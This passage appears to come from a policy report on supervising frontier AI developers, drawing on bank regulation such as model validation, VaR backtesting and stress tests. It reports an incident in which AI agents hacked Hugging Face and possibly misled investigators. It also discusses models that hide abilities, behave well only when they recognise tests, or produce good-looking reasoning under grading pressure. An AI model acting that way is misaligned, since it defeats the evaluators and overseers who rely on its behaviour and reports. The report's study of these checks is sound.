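Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, most of them very long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect an entire limited audit to cost. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, but they thought the investigation would have been impossible in six days without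 it.

The investigators could read what the main model had done, but they could not query it, so they could not change the conditions and see whether it would do the same again. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not query the model either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, although OpenAI answered several requests for more data and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth.

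Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page account and the 91-page outside analysis came out on the same day. The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. They were not paid, but OpenAI had the right to redact almost any non-public information. A supervisor could have set its own questions and dates, and insisted on a frozen copy of the model.

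### Systems, staff and documents

Charnock and colleagues identify three sources of evidence for embedded evaluators, one of which is direct access to the developer's systems. This access lets evaluators test whether a safeguard works in practice and whether its parts work together. Live tests can also set off false alarms or interrupt real work. The developer can label the evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the alarms, but staff who know an alarm is a drill may not respond as they normally would.

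The people who build and run a safety system know things that nobody has written down. They can demonstrate a process step by step and say where they think it is weak. Bank supervisors often ask managers how they got comfortable with a particular decision, and a similar question would work well with whoever approved a new model for internal use. But employees may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Evaluators can also learn some of what employees know without a visit. For a report METR published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, internal use and monitoring.

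Documents such as incident logs and test records show how the safeguards have performed over time. They can also show that an impressive result came from a test with weak attacks. But lawyers may need to review the documents before examiners see them, and the documents contain only what someone chose to record.

Examiners can check each source against the others. If a log records that staff reviewed every serious warning within an hour, an examiner can pick ten old warnings from the system and ask the reviewers what they did about each one.

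Charnock and colleagues would start by examining how a developer monitors its internal agents, how it restricts what those agents can access, and whether its models pursue the aims it intended. They knew of no embedded assessment that had tested the restrictions, and developers may resist one because details of those controls would help an attacker. Developers also guard their training methods closely, but evaluators could begin with a random sample of training tasks, which are sensitive mainly in bulk.

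### The length and timing of visits

An embedded assessment can have a fixed length, continue until the evaluators have answered their questions, or have no end date. Unless it is continuous, the two sides must also decide what starts a new visit. The main considerations in the table come from Charnock and colleagues.

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
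| Fixed length | Both sides can plan staff, rooms and security | It ends on the agreed day even if important questions remain open |
| Flexible length, until the evaluators finish agreed tests | Evaluators can follow up surprises and repeat tests that went wrong | Costs are hard to predict, and the sides may disagree about when to stop |
| Continuous presence | Evaluators know the systems, notice changes and can check that repairs last | It ties up scarce evaluators, who may grow too close to the staff |
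| One-off visit by agreement | It is easy to set up and suits a first trial | The developer may agree only when it expects a good result |
| Scheduled visits | Evaluators can compare results over time and check earlier repairs | Staff can prepare, and the date may not match the moment of greatest risk |
| Visits after particular events | Evaluators go where the risk has changed | They depend on the developer to report the event, sometimes after the harm |
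| Unannounced visits | Evaluators see ordinary working conditions | Vetting, laptops and escorts are hard to arrange at short notice |

Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or major change. Until enough evaluators are available, they would accept regular visits of flexible length. The first two cases support their view. The investigators at OpenAI would have published a much weaker report if they had stopped after the planned two days, and a supervisor can infer little about Anthropic's monitoring in December from its state in March.

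Resident examiners can also carry out surprise checks more easily, because they already have passes, laptops and security clearance. A check may only require walking to another floor and asking to see that day's queue of warnings. The rule in nuclear regulation against announcing an inspector's arrival would be worth copying.

Event-based visits need triggers defined clearly enough that the developer can't argue they haven't been met. Suitable triggers include a jump in a model's abilities, new tools or permissions for internal agents, a change to the monitoring, and the failure of a safeguard. A supervisor could legally require the developer to report these events and have resident examiners check the reports against the company's change records. A private evaluator usually has to trust the developer to disclose them.

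### The terms of engagement

Private evaluators depend on a contract, which they should negotiate before they find anything embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that it cover access, information handling, independence and legal protection.

The contract should give evaluators the same access as equivalent employees and set out how they can ask for more, because nobody can list in advance everything an investigation will need. A deadline for the company's answer would help, since a short visit could otherwise end before the company replied.

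Strict rules on what evaluators can take out of the building, such as a ban on removing copies, can give the developer less reason to refuse them documents inside. Notes are harder to handle, because a developer that reviews them learns which faults the evaluators are pursuing. As a compromise, a third party can hold the notes until the developer and the evaluators agree on what may leave.

Evaluators also need a promise that the company won't sue them for testing in good faith within the agreed limits. Many companies already make similar promises to security researchers who report flaws in their software. Without such a promise, evaluators might test less aggressively for fear that getting past a safeguard would break the law. The contract should also preserve any right evaluators have to report wrongdoing to the authorities.

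For a public supervisor, a statute can settle most of these points for every developer at once. Private experts appointed by the supervisor would still need written terms, but they would contract with the supervisor, so the developer could not negotiate those terms.

### The promises of 2026 and what followed

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Dario Amodei promised this access in September, about two weeks after the OpenAI investigation came out. The offer included desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not promise such access.

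The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, endorsed the idea and published minimum conditions for such arrangements to be credible. Charnock and colleagues draw on these conditions to recommend that evaluators keep full editorial control of their reports and disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. They also recommend that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result.

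Anthropic acted quickly on its promise, announcing a partnership on 18 September with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would evaluate models and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. That is about $200 million a year each, more than ten times what METR received from its largest known grant in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

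Accenture could supply the staff that small nonprofits lack. But it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. This is in tension with the Forum's condition on commercial ties. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Anthropic had started to give a METR team employee-like access by 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Hugging Face would bring the perspective of a victim of a failed safeguard, but it might find it harder than METR to seem neutral about Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

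Charnock and colleagues describe only one embedded assessment at OpenAI, the August investigation, which came before Altman's promise. These promises still matter to a supervisor because they weaken any claim that such access is impossible, and because a legislature could write into law the terms Anthropic has already offered.

### Trade secrets, legal exposure and staff time

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices will learn things the developer did not mean to show them. They may overhear a conversation about the next model or see how engineers solve a problem that a rival is stuck on. International nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty. They are allowed to visit only agreed "strategic points" in a facility, and the country they inspect can refuse a particular inspector. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, and the owner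 logs every session.

Some of these precautions would defeat the purpose of an embedded assessment. If a developer lets evaluators talk only to staff who work on the agreed topic, the evaluators are less likely to find a problem nobody anticipated. A developer with a veto over individual examiners could turn away the most demanding ones. Restrictions on what examiners take out, and on where they work next, interfere less with the assessment. Charnock and colleagues argue that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor.

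Developers also worry about lawsuits, because an evaluator's records can become evidence. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators takes on a legal risk that a more secretive rival avoids. The contract can require evaluators to warn the developer of any legal demand for their records and to ask the court to keep them confidential. It could also let the developer withdraw before publication, but then the worst findings would be the most likely to go unpublished.

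Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass them would provide no assurance. A law requiring every frontier developer to admit examiners would spread the burden more fairly. It could also protect privileged documents shown to the supervisor, as American banking law does.

Hosting examiners also takes staff time, but this burden is easier to limit. The company has to vet them, set up their accounts, answer their questions and sometimes escort them, although it does much of this for any new employee. Standard contracts would save some of the lawyers' time. One member of staff can coordinate requests, as long as examiners remain free to approach other employees directly. The company could also use some of the evidence in the summaries of internal risks that California requires, by default every three months.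 For comparison, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

The burden is probably heavier for the evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and each evaluator placed inside a developer is unavailable for other tests. A supervisor that wanted resident teams at several developers would have to compete for evaluators with the developers' own embedded programmes, one of which has at least $2 billion in planned investment.

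## Checking the developer's own evidence

A developer will already have run far more tests than on-site examiners could repeat, so for each important safety claim, the examiners have to decide how much of that work to accept. Bank supervisors have faced this choice since the 1990s, when they began letting large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed.

### Five degrees of reliance

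Suppose a developer tests its new model on 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice computer and find hidden text. The developer decides beforehand that 20 successes would be a warning sign. The model succeeds in 12, and the developer concludes that the model could not break into a well-defended company.

Examiners rely most heavily on the developer when they only read its report. They can check whether the conclusion follows from the figures, and here they might object that practice machines are a poor guide to a defended network. However, they cannot tell from the report whether the figures are correct.

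Supervisors need to inspect the transcripts and scores to find bad data. If a model solved 12 of 40 exercises, but the practice computer crashed during nine of the 28 failures, excluding those nine raises its score from 30% to 39%. Unpublished figures can also change how readers interpret a true statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August risk report described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the speed-up was close to 2 or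 much lower, such as 1.3.

Examiners can also rerun the developer's test with the same model, prompts and scoring. A small difference between the two scores would be ordinary chance variation, but a large one would suggest that something went wrong the first time or that the developer's description left something out. Rerunning a test this way requires a near-identical version of the model and very complete records, which developers often can't supply.

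If the result holds up, examiners can then change the developer's assumptions. They might allow ten attempts at each exercise instead of one, or give the model better software tools. If the model then solves 22 exercises, it has passed the warning mark, and the developer's reassuring conclusion depended on how many attempts or which tools it had allowed.

The examiners who rely least on the developer replace its test with their own, run for example on a copy of a company's network with people defending it. This is the only way to find out what the developer's test failed to measure.

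The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates these options into "confirmation" and "robustness." Confirmation means reviewing the developer's reasoning and methods or repeating its tests. Robustness means testing the same safety claim by different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. A confirmed result can still be misleading, because a badly chosen test may give the same answer every time. Changing the assumptions falls between the two, since it keeps the developer's exercises but changes the settings.

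| What examiners do | When it is enough | What they would still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the report | The claim matters little, or the report's own figures already refute it | Errors and omissions in the data |
| Inspect the raw data | The method is sound and the main doubt is whether the developer reported it fairly | Faults that leave no trace in the records |
| Rerun the test | The result is surprising or close to a limit, and the method is sound | A test that measures the wrong thing |
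| Change the assumptions | The conclusion holds under every reasonable setting | Dangers that the exercises do not cover |
| Replace the test | The harm would be severe, or nobody has shown that the original test predicts it | Dangers that the new test does not cover either |

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous level of ability, while a model near or above that level might also benefit from robustness testing. This saves effort sensibly, but it relies on the developer's own measurement of how far the model is from that level. If the developer's tests are too hard for reasons unrelated to the dangerous ability, a dangerous model can seem far from that level. A supervisor should therefore use a different method at least occasionally for every severe harm, even when the model scores low on the developer's tests.

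### Model validation applied to one test

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set out how banks should check their models, in guidance known as SR 11-7. It divided validation into an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Supervisors can apply all three parts to the 40 hacking exercises by treating the test as the model to be validated.

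To check the conceptual soundness of a model's design, a bank's validators ask why the builders chose their data and assumptions and whether the evidence supports those choices. For the hacking test, examiners would ask whether the exercises require the skills of a real attack or only skill at puzzles, a doubt that the Frontier Model Forum also raises. A real attacker has to plan many steps, avoid detection and recover from mistakes. Examiners would also ask why the developer set the warning mark at 20 successes, and whether solutions to the exercises were available online when the model was trained. A reviewer can do most of this from documents, but would not find errors in the test's physical setup there, such as a wrongly connected cable.

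Ongoing monitoring covers such mistakes. Under SR 11-7, it included process verification (checking that every part of a model works as designed) and benchmarking (comparing a model's results with those of another model or data source). Examiners would confirm that the practice computers were running, that the scoring program recognised correct answers, and that the network was sealed from the internet. They would repeat the test whenever the developer gave the model new tools, and retire exercises that every new model solves.

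Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. A bank that predicted 2% of its borrowers would default can count the defaults. The prediction from the hacking test is that the model could not break into a well-defended company, so one confirmed break-in would refute that prediction. A year without break-ins would be weaker evidence in its favor, because nobody may have tried. Examiners can learn more from intermediate predictions, such as the score the developer expects its next model to get, which they could ask the developer to write down before testing. A developer whose predictions are repeatedly far off does not understand its models' progress well enough to forecast their dangers.

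Effective challenge applies to all of these checks. SR 11-7 defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes. Under that guidance, effective challenge depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. An examiner could ask an AI developer for every objection that reviewers raised to a test over the past year and the outcome of each. If reviewers raised 30 objections and none led to a new test, a different threshold or a delayed release, they probably lack influence, even if their reports are good.

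Outside evaluators have had some influence of this kind. After METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a revised document in March, and METR expected the public version to change accordingly. METR published reviews of both versions and an account of the differences. Something similar happened with the February report on automated research. Getting a report corrected is worthwhile, but SR 11-7 set a higher standard, under which a bank's validators are supposed to be able to change the model itself.

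### What the 2026 revision changed

The replacement guidance of April 2026, SR 26-2, kept the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge but made them easier for banks to adapt or ignore.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks concerned | Those the two agencies supervised, in proportion to size and complexity | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
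| Falling short of it | Examiners often criticised banks for this | Does not lead to supervisory criticism by itself |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general, including some based on expert judgement | "Complex" quantitative methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules are out |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how much it matters |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Expressly left out |

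Under SR 26-2, the amount of checking depends largely on a model's "materiality", which combines how much business depends on its output with the purpose it serves. That would be a good principle for AI tests too, because a test that decides whether a developer releases a model deserves much more scrutiny than one reported in a marketing table. The Federal Reserve also now accepts that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining a model's theory. This approach suits AI better than the older one.

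Another change in SR 26-2 would transfer badly to AI. It lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if the bank has an urgent business need and takes extra care. An AI developer racing its competitors nearly always has such a need. A supervisor that copied this exception should require the developer to name the senior person who invoked it, set an expiry date, and restrict the model in the meantime.

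Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists three other documents that the revision withdrew along with SR 11-7, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and the OCC's model risk handbook for examiners. Banks are still responsible for the AI they use. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative and agentic systems remain subject to banks' general risk management, and that the agencies plan to seek public comment on how banks should manage them.

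### Backtesting a claim about a safeguard

The best-developed form of outcomes analysis is backtesting, which compares past predictions with results. Large banks, for example, calculate their value at risk (VaR) each day. If a bank's VaR at the 99% level is $50 million, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Each day with a larger loss is called an "exception". In 1996, the Basel Committee adopted a rule for deciding how many exceptions are too many.

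The rule covers 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average, but luck plays a part. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. This gives an 8.1% chance of no exceptions, 20.5% for one, 25.7% for two, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. These add up to 89.2%, so a perfectly correct model will still produce five or more exceptions about 11% of the time.

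The Committee therefore created three zones. A bank with 0 to 4 exceptions is in the green zone and faces no penalty. A bank with 5 to 9 is in the yellow zone, where the supervisor asks for an explanation and normally makes the bank hold more capital, with a larger increase for each additional exception. A bank with 10 or more is in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong, because a correct model would produce that many exceptions by chance only about once in 4,000 years of testing.

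The same arithmetic applies to a developer's claim that a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests. Examiners send 250 such requests to the released product and count how many get through. The table shows the chance of each outcome for different true miss rates.

| True miss rate | 0 to 4 misses | 5 to 9 misses | 10 or more misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, as claimed | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
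| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19% | 80% |

A filter with five times the claimed miss rate would almost certainly fail to reach the green zone, but one with twice the claimed rate would reach it 44% of the time. Examiners who saw three misses therefore could not conclude that the 1% claim was right. With 2,500 requests, they could tell a 1% miss rate from a 2% one. If they objected at 32 misses or more, they would wrongly reject a filter with a true rate of 1% about one time in ten, and would hardly ever pass one with a rate of 2%. Much rarer failures need a different calculation.

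Unlike a bank's trading loss, which is known the next morning, a filter's misses go unrecorded because the filter did not flag them. Suppose one user request in 100,000 is dangerous. A random sample of a million would contain about ten dangerous requests, and a filter with a 1% miss rate would probably have caught them all. Examiners therefore have to write dangerous requests themselves, and these may be easier to catch than a real attacker's. The requests also have to differ from one another. If 250 requests are small variations on one trick, they may nearly all fail or nearly all succeed, and the calculation would greatly overstate the evidence they provide.

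Examiners should also ask what a 1% miss rate means for safety. Unlike a trader, who cannot repeat a bad day, an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. So even if the developer's claim is true, its safeguard could be inadequate unless the developer also bans people who keep trying.

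### Why a company's own models tend to flatter it

Under international rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could ask to use its own estimates of how likely its borrowers were to default. Lower estimates let the bank hold less capital. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in "The Limits of Model-Based Regulation", using loan records from the German central bank.

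Banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank used its own models for some loans and fixed rules for others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig could therefore compare loans within a bank, where management and economic conditions were the same. They found that banks systematically understated risk in the portfolios where their models set the capital requirement. In a 2016 version of the study, they estimated that predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low, so loans predicted to default at a rate of 2% might actually default at 2.5 to 3%. Banks with more to gain understated the risk more. They also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew the true risk.

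Matthew Plosser and João Santos, in "Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models", looked at American loans that several banks had made jointly to one company. The banks in each group were estimating the same borrower's chance of default, so differences between their estimates could not come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from low estimates, tended to give lower ones. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so it was not simply that some banks had more optimistic staff.

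Neither study proves that anyone lied. A team can get a flattering model by trying several versions in good faith and keeping the one its managers like, and an AI developer could do the same with its tests. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, and it may be smaller. Developers also have some reason to exaggerate their models' abilities, because impressive models attract customers and investors, but that incentive is weaker for a test whose result could delay a release.

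A supervisor could borrow Plosser and Santos's method by giving several developers the same model with downloadable weights and asking each to measure its hacking skill by its usual procedure. If one developer's testers consistently measured less skill than the others did, the supervisor would have reason to doubt that developer's low scores for its own models. This would be cheaper than giving every developer's model a common test, although testers who knew about the comparison might try harder than usual.

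### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The losses came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. One of the office's London traders had taken positions so large that other traders called him the London Whale.

In January 2012, the office went over its VaR limit, which should have forced it to cut its positions or explain itself. At the end of the month, the bank approved a new VaR model that the office had already been preparing. The office's measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million without the office selling anything. The traders kept buying, and by the end of March the portfolio had roughly tripled since the start of the year.

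JPMorgan had a group that validated models, and in January 2013 the bank's own task force described how that group had failed in reviewing a new value-at-risk (VaR) model. The bank's Chief Investment Office had given the job of building the model to someone who had never built a VaR model. Staff under pressure from the office's VaR limit urged the reviewers to hurry, and there was some evidence that they did. The reviewers concentrated on the method and on test results that the office supplied. They did not compare the new model's figures with the old one's because they thought the new model's greater sophistication made this unnecessary. They accepted very limited backtesting because the office said it lacked the historical data.

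The model ran on spreadsheets, and someone copied the figures into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. This probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. The reviewers knew the manual process was a weakness and approved the model on condition that the office automate it, but the office never did. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

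The bank's supervisors could have caught the problem. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses in 2013 found that JPMorgan had told the OCC about both the broken limit and the new model in its regular reports, and that the OCC had asked no questions. When reports on the office stopped arriving in early 2012, OCC staff took months to notice. More than a year earlier, the OCC had told the bank to document the office's investment decisions better, but it did not check whether the bank had. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed had planned to examine the office in 2008 and again in 2010, but did not do so either time.

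SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank approved the model, so a lack of guidance did not cause the failure. The group was formally independent but gave way when the business was in a hurry. The bank's supervisors had the information in their files but did not routinely act on it.

If a risk measure suddenly improves just after a company changes how it measures, examiners have reason to look harder. They should ask the company to run the old method alongside the new one for a while and explain any difference in the results. This applies to AI developers too. Between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It disclosed the changes and may have had good reasons for them, but an examiner would still want to see how the newest models compared with the February thresholds.

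### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It based this conclusion on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that any misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

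When Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this section in October, their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They accepted its conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk if it had existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

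So METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but not on the reason for it. The reason matters because it affects how long the rating stays valid. Good monitoring might protect against the next model as well as the current one, but limited ability protects only until a more capable model arrives, which may happen within a few months at a frontier developer. An examiner who recorded only the word "low" would lose the most useful part of METR's judgement. It would be better to record which abilities the models lacked and require a new assessment as soon as a model acquires them.

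The claim about unknown misalignment shows how hard it is to check such an argument by reading it. Anthropic supports the claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Based on each line alone, it calls unknown misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely"; based on all four, it calls it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if each would probably fail for a different reason. But if a model can recognise tests and behave well in them, the direct tests would be misleading, and the experience with earlier models might be too if it came from similar tests. The combined evidence could then be little stronger than a single line of evidence.

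Anthropic's own disclosures also gave examiners something to follow up. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed an instance in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, as well as training that had put considerable grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to produce it regardless of what the model is really doing, so examiners would need to know how much of the safety case relied on reading that reasoning.

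METR's staff made small changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept their conclusions. On the scale of five degrees of reliance, their review counts as "reading", though they read a fuller text than the public got. For its November review of the same report's section on automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data. In that review, it found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which was a sharper disagreement with the company than in the other review. The comparison is loose because the two sections cover different risks.

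Some questions remained open even with more data. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where they have to rely on METR's account.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who went to OpenAI in the summer, doubts that checking companies' claims is the right place to start (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. For instance, it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment test means that a model is well behaved or that training taught it to pass. Cotra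 wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the company.

The objection is fair for claims like "the risk is low", for which no backtest exists. It is weaker for narrower claims, such as a filter's miss rate or the share of warnings that staff read within an hour. A supervisor, unlike a voluntary evaluator, can also send a vague claim back. It could require the developer to state, before the next assessment, what result would lead it to raise the rating from "low".

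## Running the supervisor's own tests

A supervisor that only checks a developer's evidence still depends on the developer's choice of tests. An AI supervisor could avoid this by running its own tests, as the Federal Reserve does in its annual stress test of large banks. One part would be easier for AI, because examiners can give a model a practice network and watch it try to break in, whereas they can't put a bank through a trial recession.

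### The 2009 stress test

By early 2009, investors could not tell how much more American banks would lose on mortgages and other loans. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators responded by simultaneously testing the 19 American banking groups with more than $100 billion in assets. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, described the procedure in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a speech he gave four days after the results came out.

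The regulators first wrote two scenarios for the economy over 2009 and 2010. The baseline followed professional forecasts. The "more adverse" scenario had a deeper recession, with unemployment averaging 10.3% in 2010 and house prices falling further. Each bank then estimated its losses and income under both. As a guide, the regulators supplied ranges of likely two-year losses. In the adverse scenario, these were 3–4% for prime mortgages and 21–28% for subprime ones, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. A bank could go outside a range if it had evidence for its figure.

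Banks also had to submit detailed data in a standard format. For home loans, they broke the figures down by loan type, loan size relative to the value of the house, the borrower's credit score and the year of the loan. More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks reviewing the material. They looked for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions in the banks' estimates, and changed figures they disagreed with. They also ran their own statistical models on the standard data, so they could see when one bank expected unusually low losses on a kind of loan that other banks also held.

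The Federal Reserve (2009) estimated that the 19 banks would lose $599.2 billion on the adverse path. They would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. The banks could cover about $363 billion of the total from income and reserves. The regulators wanted each bank to end 2010 with capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets and common equity (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) of at least 4%. Ten banks fell short by a total of $185 billion. Asset sales, changes to the banks' existing capital and better earnings than the test assumed had covered $110 billion of that since the end of 2008, which left about $75 billion to raise.

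Regulators normally keep examination results secret, but this time they published figures for every bank. The ten banks had 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. Any that could not find private investors could take money from the Treasury. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2009) reported that the ten banks' common equity had risen by more than $77 billion by November.

Regulators probably ran a more honest bank stress test because the Treasury had money to support weak banks. Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, points out that Congress had already provided $700 billion, and that regulators are reluctant to expose a weak bank publicly unless they can contain the damage. An AI supervisor would face a similar temptation to go easy on a model that millions of people already used. It would need a prepared response to a bad result, such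 as limiting the riskiest features to vetted customers while the developer fixed the safeguards.

The Federal Reserve has tested large banks every year since 2011, and it came to rely on its own models instead of adjusting the banks' estimates. Since 2020, the results have directly determined part of each bank's capital requirement, called the "stress capital buffer". The buffer equals the fall in the bank's common equity ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% and its dividends amount to 0.5%, its buffer is 4%, on top of the basic requirement of 4.5%.

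### What the supervisor still gets from the company

In a stress test, the supervisor uses its own scenario and loss models but relies on the bank's data. Suppose a bank lends $225,000 on a house that its appraiser values at $300,000. In the supervisor's model, the loan is 75% of the house's value. If the house would really sell for $240,000, the true figure is 94%, and the loan is far riskier than the model shows. A better model would not fix this, so examiners have to pull loan files and check the appraisals. Stress testing therefore supplements on-site work but does not replace it.

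| Step | Bank stress test | AI examination | What still depends on the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | The same recession for every bank | The same attackers, budgets and targets for every developer | Nothing, unless companies help to write it |
| Standard data | Loans broken down by type, borrower and year | Model versions, tools, safeguards and test records on one form | Almost everything |
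| Supervisor's estimate | Its own loss models | Its own private tasks, prompts and tools | The bank's data; the model version and servers that the developer provides |
| Comparison | The bank's estimate and other banks' results | The developer's reported score and other developers' results | The company's own figures |
| Publication | Results for each bank | Results for each developer | Nothing, unless the company can redact them |
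| Consequence | More capital | Restrictions fixed in advance | How well the company carries them out |

AI examiners can observe the model's performance directly, so they depend less on the company's data than bank supervisors do. But they can learn little about a model's effect inside the company from its score on a few tasks. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR relied mainly on one task, based on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and interview questions. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A supervisor could demand the records behind the company's answers and write its own summary.

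### Turning the procedure into an AI test

A threat scenario should specify who the attackers are, what they can spend, what they want and what counts as success. For example, two people with ordinary programming skills and $20,000 to spend on AI try to steal patient records from a mid-sized hospital within two weeks. The AI Security Institute suggests taking the prompts for such a test from recorded sessions with real beginners, because an expert tester would ask better questions than the imagined attacker. The institute also found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a supervisor would need several scenarios. The supervisor should also measure how far people with the same skills get with only a search engine.

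For the standard submission, every developer would fill in the same form, using common definitions of an attempt and a success. If one developer allowed a model ten attempts per task and another allowed only one, the form would show the difference. Developers would also state the score they expected on the supervisor's private test, as banks submitted their own loss estimates in 2009.

The supervisor then runs its private tasks using its own elicitation methods. It needs one set of tasks to find the best prompts and tools and another to score the model. If examiners use the same tasks for both, they may tune their tools to those tasks and overstate the model's ability. The AI Security Institute uses AI models to mark long written answers with experts' marking guides, and calibrates their marks against human marks.

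Examiners should decide what they will do about each possible result before they see any. This makes it harder for them to excuse a national champion or single out a company the government dislikes. The institute says it aims to define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold. The 2009 regulators were less strict, at least in public, since they explained the 6% and 4% targets only the day before they released the results.

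### An invented comparison of three developers

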